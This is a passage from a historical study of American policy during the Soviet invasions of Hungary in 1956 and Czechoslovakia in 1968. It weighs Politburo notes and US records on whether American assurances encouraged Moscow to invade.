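In May 1958 Eisenhower approved a new policy for Eastern Europe, NSC 5811/1, parts of which appear in the U.S. Department of State's *Vol. X, Part 1, FRUS, 1958-60*. For Hungary it prescribed diplomacy, publicity, continued debate at the United Nations and help for refugees. An annex on Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which the Soviet Union had annexed in 1940, instructed officials to avoid any public statement that people there could reasonably take as a call to revolt or a sign that the United States would use force to end Soviet rule. Officials had been under orders to avoid encouraging premature revolt since 1953, but the instruction not to suggest that American force might come was new.

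A few weeks later, on 16 June, Moscow radio announced the executions of Maléter and Nagy, the prime minister whose government had asked the West to protect Hungary's neutrality. American officials discussed responding with press statements, a new United Nations report and pointed references in their pending replies to Khrushchev. The executions changed little in American policy beyond delaying a campaign to interest American businesses in trade with the satellites. On 19 June Dulles told the National Security Council that he no longer supported the campaign, because a surge of trade would look like a reward for harsher Soviet conduct. Eisenhower wanted to keep his freedom to trade, and the Council agreed to decide case by case.

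Long (2005), in a thesis on American policy towards the bloc, argues that historians are wrong to say liberation died with the Hungarian revolt, because Washington gave up the strategy but kept the long-term goal. Government papers support this. In July 1959, the week Eisenhower proclaimed a "Captive Nations Week" at the request of Congress, the Operations Coordinating Board, which oversaw how National Security Council decisions were carried out, reviewed the policy's progress. The board restated that the United States refused to accept Soviet domination as permanent, but it reported no progress in Hungary. It wrote that, given the existing balance of military power, the United States would not by choice resort to force in Eastern Europe, and it counted inciting a revolt as a form of force. American efforts therefore rested on "evolutionary development rather than the concept of liberation".

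## Why Moscow invaded Hungary, and whether Western signals mattered

In October 1956 the American ambassador had to guess at Soviet intentions from remarks at receptions, and for almost forty years historians had few better sources than memoirs. In mid-1995 the Russian archives released handwritten notes of the meetings where Soviet leaders decided what to do about Hungary. According to these notes, the leaders agreed on 30 October to negotiate a withdrawal and on 31 October to invade. The American ambassador delivered his government's assurance on the evening between the two decisions, and some critics of Eisenhower believe it signalled to Moscow that it was free to invade.

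### The Malin notes

The Presidium, the top body of the Soviet Communist Party, had eleven full members in 1956 and kept no verbatim transcripts. Vladimir Malin, who ran the party's General Department, took notes instead. *Working Notes from the Session of the CPSU CC Presidium* (Malin, 1956) usually reduces a speech to a few short phrases. It is the only known contemporary record of the key sessions on Hungary.

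Mark Kramer, a Harvard historian, translated Malin's notes for the Cold War International History Project's *New Evidence on 1953, 1956 Crises*. He warns that the handwriting is hard to read, that some pages were out of order in the archive, and that the first Russian and Hungarian editions contain errors, a few of which change the meaning. Some entries are incomplete. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's text for 28 October, the premier, Nikolai Bulganin, begins to explain who has gained power in Hungary, but the line ends before the answer. Elsewhere on the same day, Malin wrote Bulganin's name and nothing after it. Malin also left out an important speech on 3 November, in which Khrushchev reported on his talks with allied leaders. Historians know what Khrushchev said only because the Hungarian foreign minister, Imre Horváth, took his own notes at the meeting.

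### From the first intervention to the offer of withdrawal

On the evening of 23 October the defence minister, Marshal Zhukov, told the Presidium that 100,000 people were demonstrating in Budapest and that the radio station was on fire. Khrushchev wanted to send troops. Only Anastas Mikoyan, who had gone to Budapest in July to have the Hungarian party leader replaced, spoke against it. He proposed bringing back Imre Nagy and letting the Hungarians restore order themselves, with Soviet troops as a last resort. "What are we losing?" he asked. The others overruled him and sent him to Budapest with Mikhail Suslov, a party secretary, to report on events. Malin's notes of the meeting contain no remark about the West.

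In July, the Soviet army had drawn up a plan for putting down unrest in Hungary. It now sent about 31,500 troops and 1,130 tanks and self-propelled guns into Budapest and other cities and to the Austrian border. The armoured vehicles entered crowded streets without enough infantry to protect them, young Hungarians attacked them with petrol bombs, and the fighting spread. Bekes considers this first intervention Moscow's worst decision, judged by its own interests, in any Eastern European crisis between 1953 and 1981. He argues that Moscow could have waited, as it had just done in Poland, and that once it sent in the tanks, a political solution soon became impossible.

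By 28 October Suslov was reporting 350 Hungarians dead and 3,000 wounded. Nagy's government was about to announce that Soviet troops would leave Budapest and that the revolt, which the party had until then called a counter-revolution, was a national and democratic movement. Kliment Voroshilov, the Soviet head of state, called Nagy a "liquidator", and Molotov saw a slide towards capitulation. Yet by the end of the day they and all their colleagues had agreed to support Nagy's government and to pull the troops out of the capital, though not out of Hungary, if the rebels stopped shooting. Bulganin said that otherwise they would have to occupy the country, which he called "a dubious venture". Khrushchev said "we shouldn't get caught in the same company" as Britain and France, which had spent three months in a fruitless dispute with Egypt over the Suez Canal.

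On 30 October the Presidium went further and unanimously chose to negotiate and withdraw its troops rather than occupy Hungary. Khrushchev described these options as a peaceful path and a military one. Zhukov said that the troops should leave Budapest and, if necessary, Hungary, and called the affair a military and political lesson. The foreign minister, Dmitri Shepilov, was ready to withdraw them if the Hungarian government agreed. Maksim Saburov, a deputy premier, said that it was impossible to lead against the will of the people. Even Molotov wanted to open talks on a withdrawal at once. The Presidium also approved the declaration on more equal relations with the satellites that *Pravda* printed the next morning.

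Kramer thinks the Presidium may, very briefly, have been willing to accept the end of Communist rule in Hungary. If so, there was a slim chance that the events of 1989 could have happened 33 years earlier. Bekes disagrees and reads the decision as the largest concession Moscow was prepared to make to a Hungary that stayed Communist and in the bloc. He points out that when Shepilov offered withdrawal, he added that Moscow would have to struggle against "national-Communism" for a long time. Shepilov evidently expected Hungary to remain Communist, though difficult for Moscow to deal with.

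The notes fit Bekes's reading better. Khrushchev told the same session that János Kádár, by then head of the Hungarian party, was behaving well and that five of the party's six top leaders were holding firm. He still believed that a Communist party would run Hungary after Soviet troops left.

### The reversal

That belief was gone by the next morning. Mikoyan and Suslov telephoned from Budapest on 30 October to say they no longer saw a peaceful way to end the revolt, and that Hungarian units might join the rebels if the government used them. Hours later a crowd stormed the Budapest party headquarters and killed disarmed security policemen. The crews of three Hungarian tanks sent to defend the building changed sides. Nagy announced a return to multi-party government the same day, and by the morning of 31 October he had told the two Soviet envoys that he wanted Hungary to leave the Warsaw Pact.

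Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he regretted the decision to withdraw almost as soon as the Presidium had made it. On 31 October he asked his colleagues to reverse it. According to the meeting notes, translated by the Wilson Center Digital Archive, he argued that leaving Hungary would encourage the Americans, British and French, who would see it as weakness and go on the offensive. "To Egypt they will then add Hungary," he said, and he warned that the Soviet party would not accept a withdrawal. Saburov objected that the discussion was pointless after the previous day's session and that an invasion would vindicate NATO. Molotov replied that the earlier decision had been only a compromise. Saburov gave way, and the vote to invade was unanimous. They planned to set up a new Hungarian government that would ask for Soviet help, and Khrushchev was still willing to make Nagy its deputy premier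 if he agreed.

Mikoyan and Suslov flew back that evening and found the matter settled. According to Khrushchev's memoirs, Mikoyan begged for another meeting and threatened to kill himself. He argued his case again in the Presidium on 1 November, while Khrushchev was away. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's text, he asks for another 10 to 15 days to support Nagy's government and see whether the country settles down. Nobody backed him. Suslov, who had seen the same events in Budapest, now thought that only an occupation would produce a friendly government. Even Mikoyan agreed that Hungary could not leave the bloc.

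Khrushchev spent the first three days of November informing other Communist leaders. The new Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, objected to using Soviet troops. The Czechoslovak, Romanian and Bulgarian leaders strongly supported it, and Tito, to Khrushchev's relief, also agreed. Kádár, by then in Moscow, told the Presidium on 2 November that force would cause bloodshed and reduce the morale of Hungarian Communists to zero. The next day he accepted that a socialist country could not be surrendered to counter-revolution.

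### Why the Presidium changed its mind

The most immediate cause was the collapse of the Hungarian party, which the Presidium knew about before 31 October. Bulganin had said on 28 October that Communist rule in Hungary had broken down, and the Presidium had responded with concessions because it hoped that Nagy and Kádár could rebuild it. The reports of 30 October ended that hope by showing that the Hungarian army would not fight for the government and that the government no longer wanted a one-party state or the alliance.

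Soviet leaders also feared that the revolt would spread. Romania had closed its border with Hungary on 24 October, and students were demonstrating in Bucharest and among the Hungarian minority in Transylvania. On 30 October the Romanian party authorized four of its leaders to order troops to shoot to kill. Czechoslovak generals warned that rebels might cross into Slovakia. Kramer gives this fear great weight. Shepilov told the Presidium that without decisive action "things in Czechoslovakia will collapse", but he said so on 1 November, a day after the decision to invade. Malin's notes for 31 October record no mention of the revolt spreading.

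On 31 October, Khrushchev argued for invading to protect Soviet prestige after Suez. He and his colleagues wrongly assumed that Washington was behind the attack on Egypt, a Soviet friend, and he did not want to lose both Egypt and Hungary in one week. Kramer believes that Moscow would have invaded even without the Suez crisis, which he thinks only hastened the decision. This is plausible, because the army's unreliability and Nagy's wish to leave the alliance had nothing to do with Egypt. The crisis also gave Khrushchev what he called a "favorable moment", with Britain and France tied down. Once the attack on Budapest had begun, the Presidium turned back to Egypt. Its notes for 4 November, held in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, list more active help for Egypt among the tasks ahead, and Bulganin threatened London and Paris with rockets the next day.

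Khrushchev also had rivals at home to consider. He told Tito that if Hungary were lost, people in the Soviet Union would say that everyone had obeyed while Stalin was in command, and that the new leaders had brought defeat. Molotov, Voroshilov and Lazar Kaganovich, another of Stalin's old lieutenants, had been attacking Mikoyan's reports all week, partly to damage Khrushchev. But Molotov and Voroshilov had both accepted the withdrawal on 30 October, so they did not force Khrushchev to reverse it. He was guarding against what they would say later. In June 1957, when Molotov and his allies tried to remove him, Molotov accused him of "dangerous zigzags" in Eastern Europe.

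China's role is less clear. A delegation led by Liu Shaoqi, Mao Zedong's deputy, was in Moscow throughout the week, and Bekes thinks it pressed the Presidium into offering the withdrawal. In Kramer's account, Liu still opposed intervention on 30 October and changed his mind at the airport on 31 October, after the Soviet decision to intervene. But according to Malin's notes, Liu told the Presidium before the end of the 30 October session that the troops must stay in Hungary and in Budapest. If Malin wrote this down correctly, China stopped supporting a peaceful course before Khrushchev did.

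### Did the American assurance give a green light?

None of these explanations depends on what Washington said. The Soviet leaders may still have needed to know that an invasion would not bring war with the United States, and they could have learned this from Dulles's statement that America did not see the satellites as potential military allies. The table lists the remarks in the notes that most directly concern the West or a wider war.

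| Date | Speaker | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October | Voroshilov | American secret services are more active in Hungary than Mikoyan and Suslov |
| 30 October | Zhukov | Military transport aircraft are gathering near Vienna |
| 31 October | Khrushchev | The "imperialists" would see a withdrawal as weakness and go on the offensive |
| 31 October | Probably Khrushchev | "There will be no large-scale war" |
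| 31 October | Saburov | An invasion would vindicate NATO |
| 1 November | Bulganin | "The international situation has changed" |
| 1 November | Mikoyan | It would be a different matter if Hungary became a base for imperialism |
| 2 November | Not named | The enemy wants to use Hungary as a base against the Soviet Union |

The last remark comes from Malin's short entry on the plan of operations, and Soviet commanders used it in their order to the troops, so it may have been only propaganda. The sentence about a large-scale war is the only direct statement on the subject, and it comes at the end of a list of tasks, with no reason given. Khrushchev may have relied on the American assurance, but he could equally have reasoned from the absence of Western military preparations, Britain and France's commitment in Egypt, or American behaviour during the East Berlin rising of 1953.

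The order of events gives the green-light claim little support. Dulles made his statement publicly on 27 October, and for the next three days the Soviet leaders moved towards withdrawal. The claim therefore depends on the private message, which Bohlen delivered to Zhukov and Molotov on the evening of 30 October. Both men spoke at the meeting that reversed the policy, which is consistent with the claim. But the bad news from Budapest arrived at about the same time and could also explain the reversal.

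Malin's notes for 31 October do not mention the assurance. This does not prove that it played no part, because Malin compressed Khrushchev's whole opening statement into about ten lines, and Zhukov or Molotov could have told Khrushchev about Bohlen's message before the meeting. The notes also omit the killings at the party headquarters and Hungary's wish to leave the Warsaw Pact, which historians count among the causes of the invasion. But cables from Budapest show that both alarmed Moscow, whereas the notes of later sessions contain no clear reference to the assurance. Bulganin's remark on 1 November comes closest. Kramer lists five things Bulganin might have meant: new intelligence about the West, Suez, China's change of mind, Hungary's break with the Warsaw Pact and warnings from neighbouring countries.

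Khrushchev's statements on 31 October are better evidence than the omissions from Malin's notes. Dulles and Eisenhower had wanted to convince Moscow that it could let Hungary go without the West exploiting the loss. Khrushchev argued that the West would exploit it, so either he had not taken in the assurance or he did not believe it. He could still have concluded from it that the United States would not fight. Bekes thinks Moscow understood the Dallas speech this way, but he cites no Soviet document for it.

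Bekes also argues that the Soviet leaders cannot have feared Western intervention, since otherwise they would have discussed it at length and mobilised their forces. This goes a little too far, because there are signs that they considered the possibility. Zhukov thought the aircraft near Vienna worth reporting, though Malin did not note whose they were. According to Kramer, one of the first tasks of General Mikhail Kazakov, a commander of the second invasion, was to put enough troops on the Austrian border to deter a Western move. The Soviet leaders seem to have thought Western intervention unlikely and taken a small precaution against it. The assurance may have made them more confident, but the evidence does not support the claim that it caused the invasion.

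### If Washington had given no assurance

On either Bekes's or Kramer's account, Nagy's government would probably have fallen even if Dulles had left the passage out of his speech and Bohlen had carried no message. Soviet intelligence would still have seen no American troops moving towards Hungary, and the Hungarian party would still have been falling apart. Bekes concludes that Washington had no political means of making Moscow give Hungary up, and that by the end of October the Soviet leaders saw no alternative to invasion. Kramer traces the decision mainly to events in Hungary and the rest of the bloc.

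If the United States had left its intentions unclear, Moscow might have delayed the invasion. When Mikoyan asked for 10 to 15 days, he could not argue that invading risked war. A colleague as hesitant as Saburov might have listened if he could. Kramer notes that the attack on the party headquarters had helped to calm Budapest, because it shocked both the government and the rebels into looking for a settlement. But a calmer Hungary in mid-November would still have been neutral and ruled by several parties, which Mikoyan would not have accepted either. American silence could also have made Moscow less willing to wait, because Khrushchev feared that the West would advance if he retreated, and he would have had even less reason to think otherwise.

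A threat to break off talks and exchanges would have faced a different obstacle. Soon after the invasion, Khrushchev told the Yugoslav ambassador, Veljko Mićunović, that he expected relations with the United States to be worse for a considerable time and was ready to accept that. He may have been hiding his concern, but relations had already worsened by then.

Bekes sees more room for Western influence after the invasion than before it. Kádár's government badly wanted to end its diplomatic isolation. In secret talks between 1960 and 1962, it agreed to free most of the people imprisoned for taking part in the revolt, and in return the United Nations dropped the Hungarian question from its agenda. Bekes suggests that similar private pressure in 1957, instead of public condemnation, might have saved dozens of people from execution.

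Khrushchev also told Mićunović that the Soviet Union had shown itself strong and resolute, while "the West is weak and divided". Bekes argues that the Western response to the invasion amounted to a firm guarantee that Moscow could use force inside its own bloc without considering what the West would do.

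## Czechoslovakia 1968: restraint before, during and after the invasion

The men who removed Khrushchev in 1964 were less certain than he had been that the West was weak. As late as July 1968, his successor as party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, feared that invading Czechoslovakia might lead to fighting with the West. The American government had more than three months that year to try to strengthen this fear, compared with a few days in 1956, but decided not to.

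### The Prague Spring

In January 1968 the Czechoslovak Communist Party replaced its long-serving leader, Antonín Novotný, with Alexander Dubček, a Slovak official little known abroad. The economy was one reason. According to the CIA's *Lessons Learned from the 1968 Soviet Invasion of Czechoslovakia*, the country had been better off than West Germany in 1948, but by 1968 its output per head was only about two-thirds of West Germany's, and Czechoslovaks blamed the old leadership.

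In April the party adopted an Action Programme of reforms. Dubček's government allowed much freer speech, gave parliament some of the party's authority and planned real elections. Newspapers began to publish freely, new political clubs formed, and some people suggested legalising non-Communist parties. Supporters called all this "socialism with a human face".

In Czechoslovakia the party led the changes itself and nobody fought in the streets, whereas in Hungary the party had lost control within hours and the rebels were armed. Dubček and his colleagues remembered 1956 and kept assuring Moscow that Czechoslovakia would stay in the Warsaw Pact. *Was 1968 a Strategic Watershed of the Cold War?* (Mastny 2005), which draws on archives from both alliances, finds that Dubček backed Moscow against Romania, the Pact's most disobedient member, at a Pact meeting in March and declared there that Soviet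 nuclear weapons already guaranteed his country's security. Thirty teachers at Czechoslovak military academies rejected nuclear deterrence and doubted that the West was a military threat at all, but even they wanted to reform the Pact, not leave it.

### Why Moscow felt threatened

Zdeněk Mlynář, a party secretary in Prague, heard Brezhnev explain his reasons in the Kremlin on 26 August, five days after the invasion. Mlynář recalls in *Nightfrost in Prague* (1980) that Brezhnev first complained that Dubček had given speeches and replaced ministers without his approval. Brezhnev then said that because Soviet soldiers had died to free Czechoslovakia in the Second World War, its western border was also the Soviet Union's, whether or not anyone was threatening it. Dubček's promises to stay in the Warsaw Pact could not satisfy Brezhnev, because he also expected to approve decisions made in Prague.

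In May the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, worried that Czechoslovakia might become another Romania and that the Pact might break apart. Party officials in Soviet Ukraine, which bordered Slovakia, feared that the reforms would spread there. The Wilson Center notes that the party chief of the border region repeatedly spoke out against the reforms in public. The Polish and East German leaders were more alarmed than Moscow. Władysław Gomułka of Poland had objected to using Soviet troops in Hungary, but on 19 April he became the first leader on record to propose occupying Czechoslovakia.

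Military considerations probably mattered less. In a war, the Czechoslovak army was supposed to lead a Warsaw Pact advance into southern Germany, so Moscow needed it to be reliable. Prague had already agreed to accept Soviet nuclear warheads, and Mastny finds no evidence that the wish to station them there had much influence on the decision to invade, although some historians have suggested that it was a motive.

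The Soviet leaders took four months to decide. On 4 April the Politburo (called the Presidium until 1966) authorised the defence minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko, to prepare an intervention. It was still undecided in early July. On 19 July Brezhnev said he preferred a political solution, partly because an invasion might provoke a military conflict with the West. Gromyko told him there was "no danger of a large-scale war now", almost the same words that Malin had noted down on 31 October 1956. Gromyko added that if Moscow let Czechoslovakia go, others might be tempted to follow.

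Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders then met at Čierna nad Tisou, a railway town on the border, and on 3 August they signed a joint declaration at Bratislava with four other Pact members. The crisis seemed to be over. In the *Telegram From the Embassy in Czechoslovakia to the Department of State* (1968), American diplomats gave Dubček much of the credit for facing down the threat of force. They also noted that the declaration obliged all its signatories to defend socialist achievements, which Moscow could later use to justify intervening.

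The Soviet leaders expected Dubček to restrain the press and the new political groups. By 6 August they had concluded that he was not doing so, and they decided to invade unless he changed course. On 13 August Brezhnev telephoned him and repeatedly accused him of "outright deceit", according to the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Leonid Brezhnev's Telephone Conversation with Alexander Dubček* (1998). On 18 August the Soviet, Polish, East German, Hungarian and Bulgarian leaders met in Moscow and gave final approval for the invasion.

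### Washington declines to warn Moscow

Soviet troops in Poland held manoeuvres near the Czechoslovak border in early May. On 10 May Eugene Rostow, the under secretary of state for political affairs, urged Secretary of State Dean Rusk to send Moscow a private warning. In *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Rostow)*, Rostow (1968) reasoned that the Russians must be hesitating and that a warning would come too late once they had crossed the border. He thought the United States had made this mistake twice before, when it failed to deter the Communist takeover in Prague in 1948 and when Eisenhower announced in 1956 that he would not intervene in Hungary. In Rostow's view, Eisenhower's announcement "gave the Soviets a full license".

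Rostow wanted Rusk and President Lyndon Johnson to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, together, that day if possible. They would tell him that the United States had no intention of interfering in Czechoslovakia, but that the use of force in Europe could set off events that neither side might be able to control. Meanwhile, NATO's military staff would prepare for an alert. Dulles had given Moscow only an assurance in October 1956, whereas Rostow also proposed a warning and some visible preparation.

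Rusk's deputy, Nicholas Katzenbach, wrote that he and the other senior officials he had consulted disagreed strongly with both the analysis and the recommendations. Rusk added underneath, "So do I." According to Bischof's *No Action* (2008), Rusk dismissed the proposal with the two words of the title, which Bischof thinks sum up the whole American response to the crisis.

On 18 July Rusk publicly denied rumours that the United States had warned the Soviet Union against intervening. On 10 August he and the CIA's director, Richard Helms, briefed Richard Nixon, the Republican candidate for president. Rusk explained that Washington should not give the Russians a pretext, and said it had been tough with them in private, though not in public. Nixon agreed that a public statement would not help.

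The record of the private talks is milder than Rusk suggested. He met Dobrynin on 22 July, mainly to protest against Soviet press reports of an American plot in Czechoslovakia involving hidden arms. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* notes that this was the first time anyone had spoken officially to Dobrynin about the crisis. Rusk stressed how restrained the United States had been. He said that if the reports were a pretext for action against Czechoslovakia, Washington would deeply regret it and US-Soviet relations would suffer.

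According to Dobrynin's report of the same conversation, though not the American version, Rusk said the matter was one for the Czechs first and foremost, and beyond that for the Czechs and the other nations of the Warsaw Pact. If he did say this, he came close to conceding that Moscow had a right to be consulted about how Czechoslovakia governed itself. Either side may have shaded its record, as Mastny points out, but the Soviet leaders would have relied on Dobrynin's. Three days earlier, Gromyko had already expressed their confidence that the West would stay out, and Rusk did little to reduce it.

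On 19 August, the day before the invasion, Eugene Rostow saw Ambassador Dobrynin at a dinner Rusk gave aboard the yacht *Honey Fitz*. Rostow told him that the Soviet decisions at Čierna seemed wise and that the Americans had tried not to complicate the problem. Dobrynin replied that Moscow appreciated it.

By then Johnson had a lot at stake in good relations with Moscow. On 1 July the United States and the Soviet Union had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aimed to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. He now wanted a summit with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and talks on limiting long-range missiles. CAFE's *A Shattering Moment* quotes his memoirs, in which he wrote that anything drastic in Czechoslovakia would derail the missile talks, at least for a time. His defense secretary, Clark Clifford, was less worried. The State Department's *Record of Meeting* shows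 that before the invasion, when they discussed dates for the summit, Clifford said Moscow would "lance this abscess one way or the other" within about three weeks. On 19 August Kosygin wrote to propose that Johnson announce the missile talks on 21 August. They would open in Leningrad on 30 September.

It is hard to say whether a warning in May would have changed anything. Mastny thinks Western officials were wrong to believe the Soviet decision depended on how the West behaved. The events that moved the Politburo did take place in Prague, and no American message could have made Dubček control his newspapers. But in July Brezhnev was worried about the West, and Gromyko could calm him because nothing the West had done contradicted Gromyko. A credible warning might at least have prolonged the argument among Soviet leaders, who were already hesitating.

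### What intelligence and NATO expected

Western intelligence followed the Soviet preparations closely. On 17 July the CIA's analysts told Helms that Moscow might intervene if it saw Czechoslovakia moving decisively towards an open break with communism or the Warsaw Pact. In early August they reported that the Soviet high command appeared to have completed its preparations. An American spy satellite photographed airfields packed with aircraft and Soviet vehicles painted with white crosses to distinguish them from identical Czechoslovak ones. But the satellite returned its film in a capsule, which the Americans did not recover until after the invasion.

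The CIA could not tell whether Moscow would use these forces, because for most of the summer the Soviet leaders had not decided. After Bratislava the Johnson administration relaxed. On 20 August Helms and two of his analysts heard that the Politburo had interrupted its holidays for an urgent meeting, and they concluded that an invasion was probably coming. Helms told the president, who replied, "Dick, that Moscow meeting is to talk about us." Johnson was thinking of the planned announcement on missile talks, which Helms did not know about.

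NATO made the same mistake with less excuse, since it had not been misled by a secret summit. On 25 July the chairman of its Military Committee reported that Soviet forces were well placed to intervene and that the alliance would probably get no advance warning. Most of NATO's experts still believed that Moscow would not use force in the end. They thought it would do so only if Czechoslovakia left the Warsaw Pact or its socialist system was in doubt, and they underestimated how readily Moscow would decide that the system was in doubt. They correctly judged, however, that the Soviet build-up was not aimed at NATO.

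The alliance had no plan for what happened next. Jacob Beam, the American ambassador in Prague, later explained that the Czechs had discouraged Western intervention. Western governments also thought that staying out was least likely to provoke Moscow.

### The evening of 20 August

Soviet troops were already on the ground in Prague when Dobrynin arrived at the White House.

| Washington time | Event |
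|---|---|
| About 6 p.m. | Soviet special forces land at Prague airport, where it is 11 p.m. |
| 7:05 p.m. | Dobrynin asks to see the president |
| 8:15–8:42 p.m. | Dobrynin meets Johnson and reads him the Soviet message |
| 10:15 p.m. | The National Security Council meets |
| About 11:30 p.m. | Rusk gives Dobrynin the American response |

Johnson thought Ambassador Dobrynin had come to discuss the summit. The transcript, later published by the State Department, begins with small talk, including about a film of Johnson's 1967 meeting with Kosygin. Dobrynin then said he had urgent instructions and read out his message.

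According to the message he read, the Soviet government was sending troops because the Czechoslovak government had asked for help against a conspiracy of external and internal forces, and the troops would leave as soon as the threat had passed. It also stated that the action in no way affected American interests and should not harm relations between the two countries. Moscow was now giving Washington an assurance about an invasion, whereas in 1956 Washington had given the assurance to Moscow.

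Johnson said he would study the message with Rusk in the morning. He had missed some words, so he asked his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, Eugene's brother, for a summary. Rostow correctly told him that the Soviet Union and other states were putting military forces into Czechoslovakia. Johnson replied that his position was the one Rusk had explained to Dobrynin in July. Then he asked whether Moscow had agreed to the next morning's announcement, which he planned to tell congressional leaders about over breakfast. He also chatted about Texas history and a grandchild due in October.

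Dobrynin was astonished, and wrote in his memoirs that Johnson, despite everything, still hoped for a meeting in Moscow. Mastny concludes that the president did not understand what he had heard until his advisers explained it. That is a little too simple, because Rostow's summary in the transcript is clear. Johnson at first treated the invasion as one more matter to settle around the summit, but within two hours he had called the National Security Council together.

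At the meeting Johnson called the invasion aggression and asked whether he could still talk to the Russians, and whether going to a summit would look as though he condoned it. Rusk, who had just heard Moscow's friendly messages about the missile talks, said the timing showed that the Soviet leaders held the United States in contempt. He also warned that Moscow could put pressure on West Berlin if Washington supported the Czechs too actively. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the United States did not have the forces to take any military action. He read Moscow's message as an order to keep out. Vice President Hubert Humphrey advised caution, since all one could do was "snort and talk".

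In 1968 nobody proposed a military response. The Council discussed what Rusk should say to Dobrynin and how to postpone the announcement. Officials in 1956 had at least considered arms deliveries, an alert and a nuclear strike on Soviet supply routes.

Rusk told the Soviet ambassador that two points in the message puzzled the American government. It could not understand the claim that Prague had asked for help, because Prague radio was reporting that the troops had come without the knowledge of the president, the prime minister, the head of parliament or Dubček. It also knew of no country outside the bloc that was planning aggression against Czechoslovakia. Wheeler had wanted Rusk to say that future relations depended on how Moscow behaved. The points the State Department passed on to the Czechoslovak ambassador the next morning contain no such warning.

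### The invasion and the response

Estimates of the invading force's size differ. The CIA gives 20 divisions and about 250,000 men, with ten more Soviet divisions moving into the positions they had left. Wheeler told a meeting on 23 August that 19 to 24 divisions had gathered, with 190,000 to 250,000 men. Mastny puts the force at half a million, which probably includes later arrivals. Nearly all the troops were Soviet, with small Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian contingents. At the last moment Moscow kept the East German combat units at home, because German soldiers would have reminded the Czechs of the Nazi occupation.

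The Czechoslovak government ordered its army not to resist. Civilians took down road signs, argued with the soldiers and kept illegal radio stations on the air. By the end of the year about 137 Czechoslovak civilians had died, some shot and others run over by military vehicles. About 2,500 Hungarians had died in the fighting of 1956.

Moscow took care not to alarm NATO. It kept its columns away from the West German border and left nearby airfields alone. Viktor Suvorov, a Soviet officer who later defected, claimed that he and his fellow officers had orders to halt and hold their fire if they met NATO troops, so that diplomats could divide the country afterwards. If so, Soviet leaders would have accepted losing western Czechoslovakia to avoid a war. Nobody has been able to check his claim because the Russian military archives are closed, and Grechko's known instruction was only to "act in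 accordance with the situation".

NATO's headquarters learned of the invasion from news agencies. Three of its top officials were on holiday, one on a boat without a radio. An early message called for vigilance but not a general alert, and the allies sent no troops towards the border. Some governments did more on their own. West Germany, Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands had their troops ready for combat, and American forces in Germany could move out at two hours' notice. A Danish general argued that the Soviets would find it inexplicable if NATO did not visibly react. In May, before the invasion, the United States had announced that it was withdrawing 35,000 troops from Germany. The alliance's most concrete response to the invasion came in November, when it cancelled planned cuts to its conventional forces.

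The Soviet delegate told the UN Security Council that Prague had requested the troops. A few hard-line Communists had secretly asked for help, but the Czechoslovak government had not. The Council voted 13 to 2 to debate the invasion, and the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution condemning it. In 1956 the Americans had taken the Hungarian case to the General Assembly within hours of the Soviet veto that year. This time Soviet troops had flown Dubček and several colleagues to the Soviet Union as captives, and the Czechoslovak leaders in Moscow agreed to withdraw their country's case from the Council's agenda. On 26 August all but one of them signed an agreement that let the troops stay until conditions were "normal".

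Rusk saw Dobrynin again on 23 August. Three days earlier, Dobrynin had spoken of external aggression and a request from Prague. A telegram in the files of the CIA (1968) records that he now justified the invasion purely by events inside Czechoslovakia. He said that Dubček was a weak leader, that the right was gaining influence, and that the country would have ended up outside the Warsaw Pact. Rusk answered that he had seen no sign of this. Dobrynin insisted that the economic reforms had nothing to do with the invasion, because Moscow considered them a matter for the Czechs alone.

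### Why the United States held back

Johnson and his advisers gave their reasons for not intervening in two meetings on 22 and 23 August. Johnson told his cabinet that the United States had no commitment to intervene, and that doing so would serve neither Czech interests nor its own. Clifford said the United States had no defence treaty with Czechoslovakia, though it had an understanding with West Germany. According to the notes, Rusk said that military intervention would mean a world war. By then Soviet missiles could destroy American cities, a danger that had been much smaller in 1956.

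The next day Rusk added that Czechoslovakia had not asked for military help or even suggested it. This was true, and it spared Johnson the kind of appeal that Eisenhower had left unanswered. But it cannot have been the main reason for staying out, because Nagy did ask for help and got only relief supplies. The lack of armed resistance in Prague cannot have been the main reason either. Rusk said on the night of the invasion that Washington could not do much if the Czechs did not raise their voices, but the Hungarians had fought for days and still received no weapons. If anything, the Czechoslovak army's decision not to fight made it easier for the United States to stay out, as it would have done anyway.

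Vietnam limited American choices in two ways. More than half a million American troops were there, which was partly why Wheeler said he lacked the forces. Johnson also hoped that Moscow would persuade North Vietnam to negotiate. In June Kosygin had written that a halt to American bombing could bring a breakthrough, and Johnson's advisers thought this very promising. Fojtek (2008), in *U.S. Foreign Policy Towards Czechoslovakia in 1968*, argues that this need for Soviet help practically ruled out any response beyond words. The argument is persuasive about the diplomacy, especially the reluctance to threaten Moscow with worse relations. Vietnam explains less about the decision not to use force, because the United States also kept its troops out of Hungary in 1956, when it was not fighting a war.

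The hope for arms control worked in a similar way. It gave Johnson a reason to stay quiet before the invasion and to look for a way back to the talks after it. It would hardly have restrained him if he had believed that the army could free Prague at a tolerable risk, but nobody around him believed that. The CIA historian judged that once Soviet troops, backed by thousands of nuclear weapons, had reoccupied the front against NATO, only a world war was likely to get them out.

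A Harvard Kennedy School teaching case on the decision lists Czechoslovakia's place in the Soviet sphere of influence among the reasons for staying out. The American records contain no statement that Moscow was entitled to such a sphere, and Johnson called the invasion aggression. But Clifford distinguished between countries the United States had promised to defend and those it had not, and the dividing line was exactly the border of the Soviet bloc. Rusk's conduct before the invasion fits even better with the idea that the United States tacitly conceded the sphere. He told Moscow that the United States had kept out of the matter, publicly denied having warned the Soviets, and may have described Czechoslovakia's future as partly the Warsaw Pact's business.

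### Did Johnson confirm the Yalta settlement?

Mlynář's memoir contains a more serious charge. At the Kremlin meeting on 26 August, he writes, Brezhnev told the captive Czechoslovak leaders that he had asked Johnson whether the United States still fully recognised the results of the 1945 Yalta and Potsdam conferences. Brezhnev said the answer, which he received on 18 August, was that the United States recognised them without reservation for Czechoslovakia and Romania, but that Yugoslavia would need discussion. "So what do you think will be done on your behalf? Nothing," he concluded.

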